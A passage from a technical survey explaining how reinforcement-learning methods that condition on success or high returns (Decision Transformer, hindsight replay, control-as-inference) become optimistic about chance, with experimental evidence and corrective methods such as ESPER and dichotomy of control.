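Users can adjust the strength of the effect with a temperature, τ, which changes the probability of a yes to exp(r/τ). Rawat writes the resulting backup as

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + τ log E[exp(V(s')/τ)]

For the choice between the gamble and the sure reward of −1, it gives these results:

| Temperature | Value of the gamble | Chance of gambling | Chance of gambling if the backup used E[V] |
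|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.07 | over 99.9% | almost 0% |
| 1 | −0.69 | 58% | 2% |
| 10 | −3.80 | 43% | 40% |
| 100 | −4.88 | 49% | 49% |

At high temperatures, the gamble's value approaches its true average of −5. The backup is then close to E[V] + Var(V)/(2τ), where the second term is a bonus for variability that shrinks as the temperature τ rises. But high temperatures also make the agent choose almost at random between good and bad actions.

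Lowering the temperature makes the agent more decisive, but with the first backup it increasingly favours the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely, while with the second it favours the action with the best average outcome. Changing the temperature therefore cannot make an agent that uses the first backup both decisive and correct about the gamble.

Some engineers choose this attitude to risk deliberately. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, credit Jacobson with introducing risk-sensitive control, which uses a formula of this kind. In their version, a positive parameter makes the controller seek risk and a negative one makes it avoid risk. As the parameter approaches zero, only the average matters. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* similarly links different values of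 1/τ to different attitudes to risk. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) gives risk its own parameter, so a user can turn off risk-seeking but keep some randomness in the agent's choices.

Seeking risk can even be useful when searching for better policies. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) studies teams whose members each see only part of the situation. A method that improves a team's policy step by step can get stuck at one that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. The paper gives high rewards extra weight to help the method find a better policy.

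This optimism is a problem when a user wants the highest average reward but accidentally gets a risk-seeking agent. Rawat calls it an "artifact" of exact inference rather than a feature of the method. Levine removes it by holding the transition probabilities fixed during inference, which produces the second backup.

### Asking for a high return

A return-conditioned model has no exponentials, but its user can cause the same problem by requesting too high a return. According to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such a model is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over actions, with the requested return as the success event. It therefore favours actions that often led to that return, regardless of what they led to the rest of the time.

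*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows the consequence with a five-state problem. The agent starts in one state and takes one of two actions, which leads to one of the other four states. The first action gives 10 or −10 with equal probability, averaging 0. The second gives 6 or 4 with equal probability, averaging 5. In the past, the agent chose between the two actions at random.

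If the user asks for a return of 10, the model always takes the first action, because the second has never produced 10. It then receives −10 half the time. Villaflor and colleagues attribute this mistake to a common rule of thumb for the Decision Transformer, asking for the highest return in the data. They note that any return-conditioned method would make the same choice.

Other success events give different results on the same problem:

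| What counts as success | Chance of taking the first action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing assumed | 50% | 2.5 |
| Russo's labels | 40% | 3.0 |
| A return of at least 4 | 33% | 3.3 |
| A return of at least 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| A return of at least 7 | 100% | 0 |
| A return of exactly 10 | 100% | 0 |
| A return of exactly 6 | 0% | 5.0 |

Asking for a return of 6 gives the best policy here, but the user would need to know that in advance. Asking for 5, the best average return, would not work because no trajectory in the data returned exactly 5. The posterior is therefore undefined, and a trained model would have to generalize from the returns in its training data.

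Choosing a target return that a good policy can reach does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the first action instead gave 6 60% of the time and −100 otherwise. A model conditioned on a return of 6 would choose the first action 55% of the time, because that action produces 6 slightly more often than the second does.

Modest targets can also lead to bad choices. Suppose an agent reaches a state where one action always gives 6 and another always gives 10. If its user has asked for exactly 6, it chooses the action that gives 6. Villaflor and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for any fixed target, since a high target encourages recklessness and a lower one can keep the agent from taking advantage of good luck.

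### Counting only returns above a threshold

Many developers count every return above some threshold as a success. Russo calls this a proxy, because it replaces the true objective with a related one, and derives how much the agent gains or loses from it. The formula compares the expected advantage at one state after conditioning on the proxy with the expected advantage after conditioning on his labels:

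gain with proxy / gain with labels = √(action-influence of proxy / action-influence of labels) × correlation

The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions, and the correlation measures whether actions that score well on the proxy also score well on the true objective.

In the five-state problem, a threshold of 4 separates the two actions 1.67 times as sharply as the labels do, and the correlation is 1. The average return therefore rises by 0.83, compared with 0.5 for the labels. A threshold of 7 separates the actions five times as sharply as the labels do, but the correlation is −1 because the threshold favours the worse action, so the average return falls by 2.5.

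Russo also simulates a choice among 100 arms. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, with individual rewards clustered near 0 and 1. The other has an average of 0.9, and its rewards are rarely far from that. The agent starts by pulling every arm equally often. Moderately high thresholds help it find the best arm much faster than the labels do, but very high thresholds make it perform worse than before.

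The reversal happens because the special arm is reliably good but seldom perfect. It scores above 0.8 on 92% of pulls, compared with about 30% for a volatile arm from the middle of Russo's range. But it scores above 0.99 on only 1.5% of pulls, compared with about 6% for the volatile arm. A developer who raises the threshold to select better behaviour will therefore succeed at first, but will eventually favour volatile arms because of their lucky high scores.

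Conditioning on high returns does not always hurt performance, even when outcomes are random. Rawat simulated a shop that had 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock under uncertain demand, and trained each method on 500 recorded episodes. A simple return-conditioned network earned 97.0% of the best possible average return, and a Decision Transformer earned 96.3%. Plain imitation, which does not condition on returns, earned 96.8%. Return conditioning made little difference here because the recorded prices were already good and luck in individual periods probably evened out over an episode.

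### Searching for the best trajectory

Some planners predict many possible trajectories, pick the one with the highest total reward, and take its first action, without conditioning on a return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, a planner of this type. It uses beam search, a technique from language generation, to extend a limited number of sequences and drop the others, favouring those with high cumulative reward.

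In the five-state problem, the search considers both actions and all four results. It ranks the results as 10, 6, 4 and −10, so it takes the first action. Villaflor and colleagues assume that the model predicts every transition correctly, but the choice is still wrong because the search chooses both the action and the next state, while the agent controls only the action.

This search can ignore probabilities more completely than a method that uses exponentiated rewards. With exponentiated rewards and a temperature of 1, the first action has a posterior probability of 98%. If its chance of producing 10 fell from one half to 1 in 1,000, the posterior would fall to 9%. A search for the best trajectory would still choose the first action whenever the 10 appeared among its candidates. A model asked for exactly 10 would also choose the first action, because no other action can produce it.

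More computation can make such a planner worse. Suppose the first action produces 10 only 1% of the time, and the planner samples possible futures at their true odds. With 10 samples of that action, it has a 10% chance of sampling that outcome and choosing wrongly. With 100 samples the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%. A planner that averaged its samples for each action would become more accurate with more samples.

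The same error is especially harmful when an opponent makes some of the moves. Villaflor and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Ozair and others tested MuZero, a game-playing program that plans by searching ahead. When MuZero planned for chess as if it were a single-player game, treating the opponent as an unknown part of the environment, its performance collapsed.

The search is sound when every action has only one possible result. Villaflor and colleagues note that sequence models had achieved their strong results mostly on deterministic benchmarks. They found the optimistic bias when they ran their own tests in simulated driving.

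### One decision can be enough

The five-state problem has only one decision, so these faults can arise without a long sequence of actions. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, makes the point with an even simpler choice between two actions. Each gives a reward of 1 with its own probability p and 0 otherwise. The optimality-variable method exponentiates each possible reward and then averages the results, which gives an action the weight p × e + (1 − p). Tolpin's alternative averages the rewards before exponentiating, which gives exp(p).

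If the two actions pay off 90% and 10% of the time, the first method takes the better one with probability 68.5% and the second with probability 69.0%. When there are only two possible results, any g that is higher for the better one lies on a rising straight line, so averaging g ranks the actions in the same order as averaging the results. With three possible results, the order can change, and the results 0, −1 and −10 were enough to make the agent prefer the gamble to the sure reward.

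Levine's formulation avoids the problem for a single step because the current state and action determine the reward. There is nothing random to average, so the order of the two operations does not matter. The log-average appears only when the agent has to value an uncertain next state. But this depends on how someone describes the problem, because a coin toss that decides the reward immediately leads to the same arithmetic as one that decides which of two rewards comes next.

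Assuming success can lead to bad gambles when chance affects the score an action earns and the success event does not count scores in proportion to their worth. Exponentiated rewards rank the routes through a maze correctly even after 100 moves if every move has a certain result. A yes-or-no goal also keeps its guarantee at any length, even when results are random. The number of steps is therefore not the exact dividing line, but the problem is more common in longer tasks because they usually have more points where chance can affect the result.

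For instance, a language model that writes one answer and stops can still learn to gamble if its graders disagree. Suppose it writes plain and bold answers equally often. Every grader gives the plain answers 8 out of 10. The bold answers get 10 from 40% of graders and 2 from the rest, for an average of 5.2. If developers keep only answers that score at least 9 and train the model to imitate them, it will learn to write only bold answers. If they instead use Russo's labels, with each score divided by 10, the share of plain answers will rise from 50% to 61%.

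## How large is the effect in trained systems?

The optimism is large in small tests that researchers built to expose it. For example, a simulated car that chooses actions by assuming the best recorded result will crash whenever the car in front brakes. In more realistic driving simulators, the effect is smaller and harder to separate from other errors. World models often predict success for robot actions that fail, but mostly for a different reason. No one seems to have measured the effect directly yet in language-model agents trained on their successes.

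### The car in front

Villaflor and colleagues published their driving tests in 2022, a year after the Decision Transformer appeared. In the simplest test, one car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time, the car in front accelerates to 10 metres per second and keeps going. The other half, it brakes as late as it can to stop just before the 70-metre mark, then drives on. The following car cannot tell in advance what the car in front will do. Its reward is the distance it covers, minus 100 if it crashes.

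The training data were about 100,000 time steps from controllers that ranged from cautious to aggressive, including some that crashed. The researchers trained each method three times and tested it on 100 runs:

| Driver | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
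| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |

When the Decision Transformer was given the highest return in the data as its target, it crashed every time the car in front braked. A car at top speed covers 100 metres in ten seconds, and the follower can come close to that only if the car in front never stops. Asking for the highest return therefore means assuming that the car in front will speed up.

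The cause is fairly clear in this test, because the other car's behaviour is the main source of randomness and the same method drove safely with a lower target. However, the lower target made the car hold back even when the road was clear. Tuning the target by hand partly corrected this, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best value "quite arbitrary" and expected it to be hard to guess in a more complex setting.

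The Trajectory Transformer crashed only when the researchers let its search include less probable futures. It then crashed in about one in six runs where the car in front braked. Its average return still rose, so it must have travelled farther in the other runs.

### Simulated towns

Villaflor and colleagues also tested the methods in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. For a benchmark called NoCrash, they trained on about 300,000 time steps from one town and tested on 25 routes through another in dense traffic. A second benchmark, the Leaderboard, adds lane changes and motorways, and its total score combines route completion, collisions and traffic offences. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs:

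| Driver | NoCrash success (%) | Leaderboard score | Leaderboard collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 95.3 ± 0.4 | 51.7 ± 8.7 | 4.6 ± 1.0 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 92.0 ± 7.1 | 63.4 ± 13.4 | 1.7 ± 1.9 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 96.0 ± 3.3 | 70.4 ± 4.8 | 1.5 ± 0.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0 ± 2.8 | 55.7 ± 9.8 | 3.2 ± 1.8 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 99.0 ± 0.8 | 66.5 ± 8.5 | 2.1 ± 0.2 |

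On NoCrash, asking for the highest return instead of a tuned one lowered the Decision Transformer's success rate by four points, but its results varied by seven points between training runs. Villaflor and colleagues write only that they "suspect" optimism caused the extra collisions and offences. On the Leaderboard, the same high target led to fewer collisions than plain imitation, whereas reckless driving would lead to more.

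The Trajectory Transformer falls short more clearly on NoCrash, scoring six points below imitation with less variation. But on the Leaderboard it finished only 66% of its routes and committed no traffic offences, so recklessness cannot be its only problem.

The best method on NoCrash was implicit Q-learning, which estimates the average value of each action and does not condition on a return. The Decision Transformer with a tuned target scored highest on the Leaderboard, although its user would have to find that target by trial runs. Return conditioning can therefore work in traffic if the user knows which return to target. This fits Russo's view that such failures come from a mismatch between the assumed success and the real objective.

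The effect is probably smaller in CARLA partly because a car in traffic can usually see what the others are doing and react. In the two-car test, a single late event decided most of the result, and assuming success distorts such events most.

### Relabelling failures as successes

A related bias occurs in hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for agents that pursue many goals. A robot that has to reach an exact position will almost never get there by trial and error, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. Hindsight replay treats the position the robot reached in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal, so every run counts as a success for some goal.

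Hindsight replay can mislead the agent because the new goal depends on how chance events turned out. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, give a counterexample that works in any finite environment with several goals. They add one action that sends the agent to a random position and freezes it there. This action is nearly useless for reaching a chosen goal, but wherever the agent lands, hindsight replay treats the jump as a good way to get there.

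Suppose there are 100 positions, and hindsight replay replays each jump five times, once with its original goal and four times with the landing position as the goal. For any given goal, about 80% of the replayed jumps succeed, although a real jump reaches the goal only 1% of the time. Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight replay always overestimates the value of the jump. In their tests, agents trained with hindsight replay learned to choose the jump every time, while agents trained with two unbiased methods learned to reach their goals.

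They also prove that the bias disappears if every action has only one possible result and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. Repeating the actions of a relabelled run from the same starting point will then always reach the new goal. These conditions hold in many of the standard robot simulations on which hindsight replay's good reputation was based. In one of these, where a robot arm pushes an object, hindsight replay succeeded and Blier and Ollivier's own unbiased methods failed, so a biased method can be the better choice when there is little randomness.

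Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as survivorship bias. They derive the same chance factor that arises from assuming success, with the relabelled goal as the success event. Their correction, USHER, weights each replayed step to cancel this factor.

They compared the two methods on tasks where chance matters:

- On a grid, the short path to the goal passes a square that disables the robot 75% of the time. Hindsight replay led the robot to take the short path, and USHER led it to take the long, safe one.
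- At a traffic light that is red for four seconds out of every six, the car trained with hindsight replay ran the red light and the one trained with USHER waited.
- A simulated robot threw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind. It hit the target 55% of the time with hindsight replay and 75% with USHER.
- A wheeled robot had to reach a goal when something might block the shorter route. In simulation, it succeeded about half the time with hindsight replay and nearly always with USHER. On the physical robot, the figures were 4 and 6 out of 10.

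The physical result is too small to be strong evidence, and the robot was replaying actions from the simulator rather than reacting to what it encountered. The best evidence that chance is responsible comes from a car-steering task in which Schramm and colleagues varied the amount of random noise. Hindsight replay did well with little noise, but its overestimates grew with the noise, much more than USHER's did. On robot-arm tasks without randomness, the two methods performed equally well.

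USHER's proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant, but the state did not include the wind. The method still improved the throwing robot's results, though it needs about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations per update.

### When return conditioning works

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for return-conditioned models that depends on three conditions. From every starting state, the requested return must occur in the data with at least some probability α. Each action must have its usual result except with a small probability ε. And the requested return must fall by each reward the agent collects, so that it always equals the amount still to come.

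If a task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's average return then falls short of the requested one by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Suppose a task has ten steps and one recorded run in ten earned the requested return. If actions fail to have their usual result once in 1,000 times, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If they fail once in 100 times, the bound is 12, more than the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing. If they never fail, and the user asks for the best return any policy can achieve, the agent behaves optimally.

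The large loss that the formula allows can actually occur. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 1 − ε and another that gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. An agent asked for a return of 1 always takes the second. With ε at 0.01, it gives up a certain 0.99 for an average of 0.01, even though the environment behaves predictably 99% of the time.

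The first condition can be hard to meet even in a deterministic task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one with H steps in which the model needs about 10^(H/2) recorded runs to learn the right first move, because almost no run earns a high enough return to show which move is right. For 20 steps, that is ten billion runs. Methods that estimate the value of each action separately avoid this problem because they can combine good steps from different runs.

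These conditions help explain why the early results looked so good. Researchers often tested return-conditioned models on D4RL, a collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran tests on several of its tasks, including an ant-like robot in a maze and a hand turning a pen, and note that none has random dynamics. Return conditioning did badly in the maze, where good runs were rare, and well with the pen, where human demonstrations were already good. The tests could therefore reveal a shortage of good runs, but not whether a method mistook luck for skill, because that mistake doesn't change the score when each action has only one possible result.

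Rawat reports that a much smaller and simpler network matched the Decision Transformer on most of the D4RL movement tasks, which suggests that most of the performance came from conditioning on the return rather than from the choice of network. Success on these tasks was therefore evidence for return conditioning, but only in deterministic settings.

### World models that predict success

Some of the most striking recent figures come from world models, but few of those figures measure optimism about chance. Measuring it requires repeating the same action from the same state, where the outcome can vary, and comparing the predicted frequency of good results with the actual frequency. Most tests instead use actions that are bound to fail, such as a robot opening its hand too early. Assuming success cannot make such an action look promising, because the action never appears in successful runs,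 so the formula is undefined for it. If a world model predicts success anyway, either its prediction does not depend on the action or the model is extrapolating beyond its training data.

*MiraBench* gave 12 world-model configurations deliberately spoiled robot actions and scored how often the predicted video showed the failure. After one model with 2 billion parameters was trained further on mostly successful demonstrations, its score for showing failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1, while the share of ordinary tasks it portrayed as completed rose from 14% to 92%.

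This looks like a direct effect of training on successes, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Before the extra training, the model rarely showed any task being completed, so general inability may explain some of the failures it got right. And a 14-billion-parameter version scored 12.8 both before and after the same kind of training.

Xu and colleagues' world model overvalued 79% of failed sequences on one set of tasks but made the opposite error on another, where it gave 99.7% of successes a value of 0.5 or less and only 2.5% of failures a value above 0.5. A model with a simple bias towards success would overestimate values on both sets. On all four sets of tasks, the model ranked successes above failures at a rate close to chance, so its values depended little on the action.

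A shortage of failures in the data does not fully explain this either. The model's original training data already contained failed runs, and repeating them more often left the share of overvalued failures at 78%. Xu and colleagues then compared two sources of 140 new failures, keeping the successful examples and the amount of training the same. The model rated successes only 0.014 higher than failures on average after training on failures from a robot's ordinary attempts, but 0.124 higher after training on failures made by altering successful runs partway through. This supports their explanation that the model had seen too few different actions in the same situation.

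The scoring method also affects the figures. In one of the tests on a physical arm, a model made 15 predictions for attempts that failed. An automatic measure classified 13 of them as closer to success, while a majority of three human raters saw success in eight.

*DreamTrue* (2026) comes closer to measuring a bias in success rates. It gave world models 240 action sequences from four robot policies and compared the predicted success rates with those in a simulator. For a baseline model, the best-fitting line was

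predicted rate = 0.087 + 0.919 × true rate

On this line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 91%. Success-conditioned transition probabilities would also inflate the apparent success rates of weak policies most, but so would any model that sometimes wrongly predicts a completed grasp, because such an error raises the apparent rate only when the policy actually fails. Training on altered actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which again points to missing examples of actions.

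Ordinary prediction error is large enough to hide a moderate bias. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on how well they could compare five robot policies. The best model's estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with the policies' true success rates. The correlation was only 0.46 for how often the policies failed through bad planning, and 0.35 for how often they failed through bad execution.

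### Agents that use tools

Developers of language-model agents filter for success on a large scale. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls fine-tuning on successful runs a standard way to train such agents. For *Marathoner* (2026), developers had an existing model attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three software setups and kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test, about a quarter of the total. The agents had network access, so chance could affect which runs passed.

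*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) argues that training on outcomes reinforces a lucky success as much as a confident one. This is true of a single run, but over many runs an action that needs luck succeeds less often, so it receives less reinforcement.

The closest observations are of agents that encounter errors. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gave agents tasks that a fatal tool error had made impossible. Agents trained by supervised fine-tuning often ignored the error message, while those trained by reinforcement learning noticed it but tried to finish anyway. The paper attributes the second pattern to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution. Successful runs contain no examples of hopeless situations, so it is unsurprising that agents handle them badly. But because the error was permanent, the agents were not misjudging the odds of a chance event.

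Other agents are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), agents tended to assume a clean starting state, for instance that a shopping cart was empty when it still held items from an earlier session. But they also treated temporary tool errors as permanent and gave up, which is hard to explain by optimism.

Language models can be too optimistic about chance events even without special training on successes. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that they can overestimate a plan's chance of success when other people's actions are unknown. This is the kind of error at issue here, but the result does not link it to how developers selected the training data.

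*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) also applies hindsight relabelling to language-model agents. It turns failed runs into training examples by finding a different task that each run did complete. On two benchmarks for web browsing and tool use, this improved results by 7.6 to 11.4% over fine-tuning on successes alone. The robot studies suggest that such agents could overrate actions that reached their new goal by luck. The higher scores don't rule this out, because the benefit of extra training data could outweigh the harm from the bias.

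Researchers could test this directly by training copies of the same agent on successful runs, each from an environment with a different rate of random tool failure, and then asking each copy how likely its next tool call is to work. If the training data include tool results, the forecasts should exceed the true success rates by the amount that the chance factor predicts.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) varied the rate of random tool failure, but did so during reinforcement learning and did not ask for forecasts. An agent with 3 billion parameters performed about as well with up to 5% of calls failing as with none, and clearly worse at high failure rates. The paper attributes this decline to the agent completing too few tasks to learn from, which would hurt its performance even if it judged every risk correctly.

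## How can luck be kept out of the conditioning?

An agent can keep luck out of the conditioning by averaging over chance events before it decides which behaviour to count as good. One way is to hold the transition probabilities fixed and let the assumption of success change only the actions. Another is to condition on something that doesn't depend on luck, such as the average result of similar runs or the advantage of a single action, instead of the final outcome. Researchers have proved that these methods work under ideal conditions. The most impressive practical results come from robots that condition on advantage, although the usual estimates of advantage still depend partly on luck.

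### Holding the transition probabilities fixed

Exact conditioning changes the action factors and the chance factors together. Levine instead looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the posterior among those an agent could really produce. Such a distribution has the form

q(trajectory) = P(s₁) × Π π(a | s) × P(s' | s,a)

where P(s₁) is the true probability of the starting state, π is the new policy, and the product runs over all the steps. Only π can change. If the prior over actions is even, the posterior is proportional to

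P(s₁) × Π exp(r(s,a)) × P(s' | s,a)

The KL divergence of q from the posterior is the average logarithm of their ratio, over trajectories drawn from q. The starting-state and transition terms appear in both expressions, so they cancel:

KL = E_q[ Σ log π(a | s) − Σ r(s,a) ] + constant

The average of −log π(a | s) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Making the divergence as small as possible therefore means maximizing

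expected total reward + expected total entropy

The agent solves this from the last step backwards. At the last step, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r). At earlier steps, the agent adds the value of what follows. Because q draws next states at their true odds, this is an ordinary average:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

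The first line replaces the backup that made the agent seek risk. For the choice between a sure reward of −1 and an even gamble on 0 or −10, the new objective gives these scores:

| Chance of gambling | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 2% (fixed transitions) | −1.07 | 0.09 | −0.98 |
| 50% (starting policy) | −3.00 | 0.69 | −2.31 |
| 58% (exact conditioning) | −3.30 | 0.68 | −2.62 |

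The agent still gambles 2% of the time because entropy counts in its favour, though it counts for less at lower temperatures.

This method also corrects the agent's assumptions about its later actions, because V(s') is the value of continuing with the new policy. In the mountain race, suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the temperature is 0.1. The runner then takes the ridge 86% of the time after a single calculation, whereas conditioning on success lowered this to 40%. Levine adds that the policy can be restricted to depend only on what the agent observes. In the hidden-coin game, the calls then cannot depend on the coin, so the game gets its correct value of 0.5.

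The method needs rewards of moderate size, and a yes-or-no success event alone does not provide them. In Levine's scheme, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of a yes, so certain failure has a reward of minus infinity. Every policy with some chance of failing then has an expected reward of minus infinity, and the objective cannot rank these policies. The user has to give success an ordinary reward instead. If the traveller at the bay gets a reward of 1 for arriving in time, and the temperature is again 0.1, he takes the road 92% of the time.

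The agent does not need to know the transition probabilities, because they cancel. It can estimate the objective from its own runs, and Levine derives a version of the standard policy-gradient algorithm that does this. The only change is to subtract the log-probability of each action from its reward. Levine finds it "a bit unsatisfying" that the result is no longer the exact posterior. The method is an example of structured variational inference, a standard technique that searches for the best approximation to the posterior within a chosen form.

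### Goals that luck does not decide

A return-conditioned model learns from recorded runs and has no separate set of transition probabilities to hold fixed. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, asked which goals such a model can reach every time. Their theorem says that these are exactly the goals for which conditioning leaves the transition probabilities in the record unchanged:

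P(s' | history, a, goal) = P(s' | history, a)

If this holds, every chance factor is 1. An agent that follows the conditioned action probabilities then produces each trajectory with its posterior probability, and every trajectory in the posterior reaches the goal.

The other half of the theorem, that a goal is reliably achievable *only* if the condition holds, is too strong. Suppose a train is equally likely to arrive early or late. After an early train, a passenger always makes her appointment. After a late one, she makes it only if she takes a taxi, which she did half the time in the past. Two thirds of her successful trips began with an early train, so assuming success raises the probability of an early train from one half to two thirds, and the condition fails. But if she conditions on success again at the station, she always takes a taxi when the train is late and never misses an appointment.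 The mistake in the proof is to treat the old record and the new agent's runs as the same. The condition holds in the new runs because they all succeed, so conditioning on success changes nothing.

Yang and colleagues found a different error in an earlier version of the theorem that ignored the agent's history. Suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices and its goal is for them to match. Nothing in the environment is random, so the condition holds trivially. But an agent that cannot remember its first choice picks at random both times, so its choices match only half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory, although they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

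A return usually violates the condition, as they show with a choice between three actions. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5, and the third is a worse gamble. The record contains each action equally often. Among runs that returned 1, two thirds took the sure action and one third took the milder gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions and averages

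2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data cannot fix this, because the model has learned the proportions correctly.

Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups that reveal what the agent did but not how lucky it was. It trains three neural networks together. The first assigns each run to a group, the second predicts each action from the state and the group, and the third predicts each next state from the history and the group. The first network is trained to form groups that improve the second network's predictions and worsen the third's, while the third learns to use any information about luck that remains in the groups. The method is called adversarial clustering because the first and third networks are trained against each other.

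In the three-action problem, the training discourages a group containing only winning gambles, because membership in it would help predict the outcome. Grouping runs by action adds no information about the outcome beyond the action itself. ESPER then labels each run with its group's average return and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on these labels. The milder gamble is labelled −2.5 whether it won or lost, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 takes only the sure action.

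Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer conditioned on returns and with conservative Q-learning, a method that makes deliberately cautious estimates of each action's value. The highest possible score on every task was 1:

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
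| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the recorded games came from a strong player and half from one that always played in that column, relying on the opponent's mistake. The paper is inconsistent about how badly return conditioning did here. Its text says the score never exceeded 0.2, but it also reports a higher figure. A rough calculation supports the higher figure. If the strong player always won and the other won 20% of the time, one win in six would come from the weaker player. An agent that mixed the two styles in that proportion would score 0.73.

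The result for 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, has a different explanation from the result for the gamble. The agent scored 1 for building a tile worth 128 and 0 otherwise, so success was a yes-or-no event, and asking for a return of 1 meant assuming it. By Russo's theorem, exact conditioning could not have done worse than the recorded play, but it could still have improved on it too little. The record mixed games by a trained player and a random one, and some of the random player's moves appeared in winning games. ESPER could separate the two players and imitate the better one. Return conditioning did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

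ESPER needs a network that predicts the environment well, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. Paster and colleagues had to tune the number of groups for each task, and results can vary depending on which groups training finds. When nothing is random, each run can have its own group, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On nine simulated robot tasks without randomness, it did about as well overall as the Decision Transformer.

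### Choosing among behaviours

Yang and colleagues identified two further weaknesses in ESPER. It removes luck in the transitions but not in the rewards, and it cannot distinguish groups that have the same average return. Suppose one group of drivers passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, with the same average return. A model conditioned on that return could mix the two and hit the obstacle.

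Their alternative, dichotomy of control, conditions on a learned code z that summarizes a stretch of behaviour. The training makes z useful for predicting actions, subject to two constraints:

MI(reward; z | history, a) = 0

MI(next state; z | history, a) = 0

Mutual information (MI) measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, z reveals nothing about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action already reveal. In practice, a network is trained to distinguish the real reward and next state from randomly drawn ones using z, and the training penalizes any z that makes this easier.

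A second network learns V(z), the average return of the runs with code z. To act, the agent samples many codes and follows the one with the highest V(z). In Yang and colleagues' example, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 10 and a 1% chance of 100. A code for the gamble has a value of 1 and a code for the guaranteed option has a value of 10, so the agent takes the guaranteed option.

The consistency theorem shows that V(z) equals the average return the agent will get by following z. The probability of a recorded run, given its code, is a product of action, reward and transition probabilities. The constraints make the reward and transition probabilities equal to the true ones, and the agent copies the action probabilities. The agent's runs therefore have the same distribution, and the same average return, as the recorded runs with that code. The theorem assumes that the record reflects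 the real environment, that the constraints hold exactly, and that the networks make no errors.

The average return is correct even if the agent has no memory, provided that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. An agent that tries to match two choices without remembering the first will produce the wrong combinations. But it will make each choice as often as it appears in the record, so the average total reward will be the same.

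Yang and colleagues first tested dichotomy of control on a choice between two arms, where the better arm pays off with probability 1 − p but appears in only a fraction p of the recorded choices. Return conditioning chose the two arms equally often, as in the earlier example of a strong prior. Dichotomy of control came close to the best possible result for every p from 0.1 to 0.5. It removed the optimism, and by choosing the code with the highest value, it also freed the agent from its old habits.

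The second test was FrozenLake, a small grid of slippery ice where the agent sometimes slides sideways. The researchers varied the slipperiness and made the recorded player choose at random 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. With 30% random moves, the Decision Transformer did about as well as dichotomy of control. At 50%, dichotomy of control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while dichotomy of control still did reasonably well. The advantage of dichotomy of control therefore depended on the quality of the recorded play as well as on the amount of chance.

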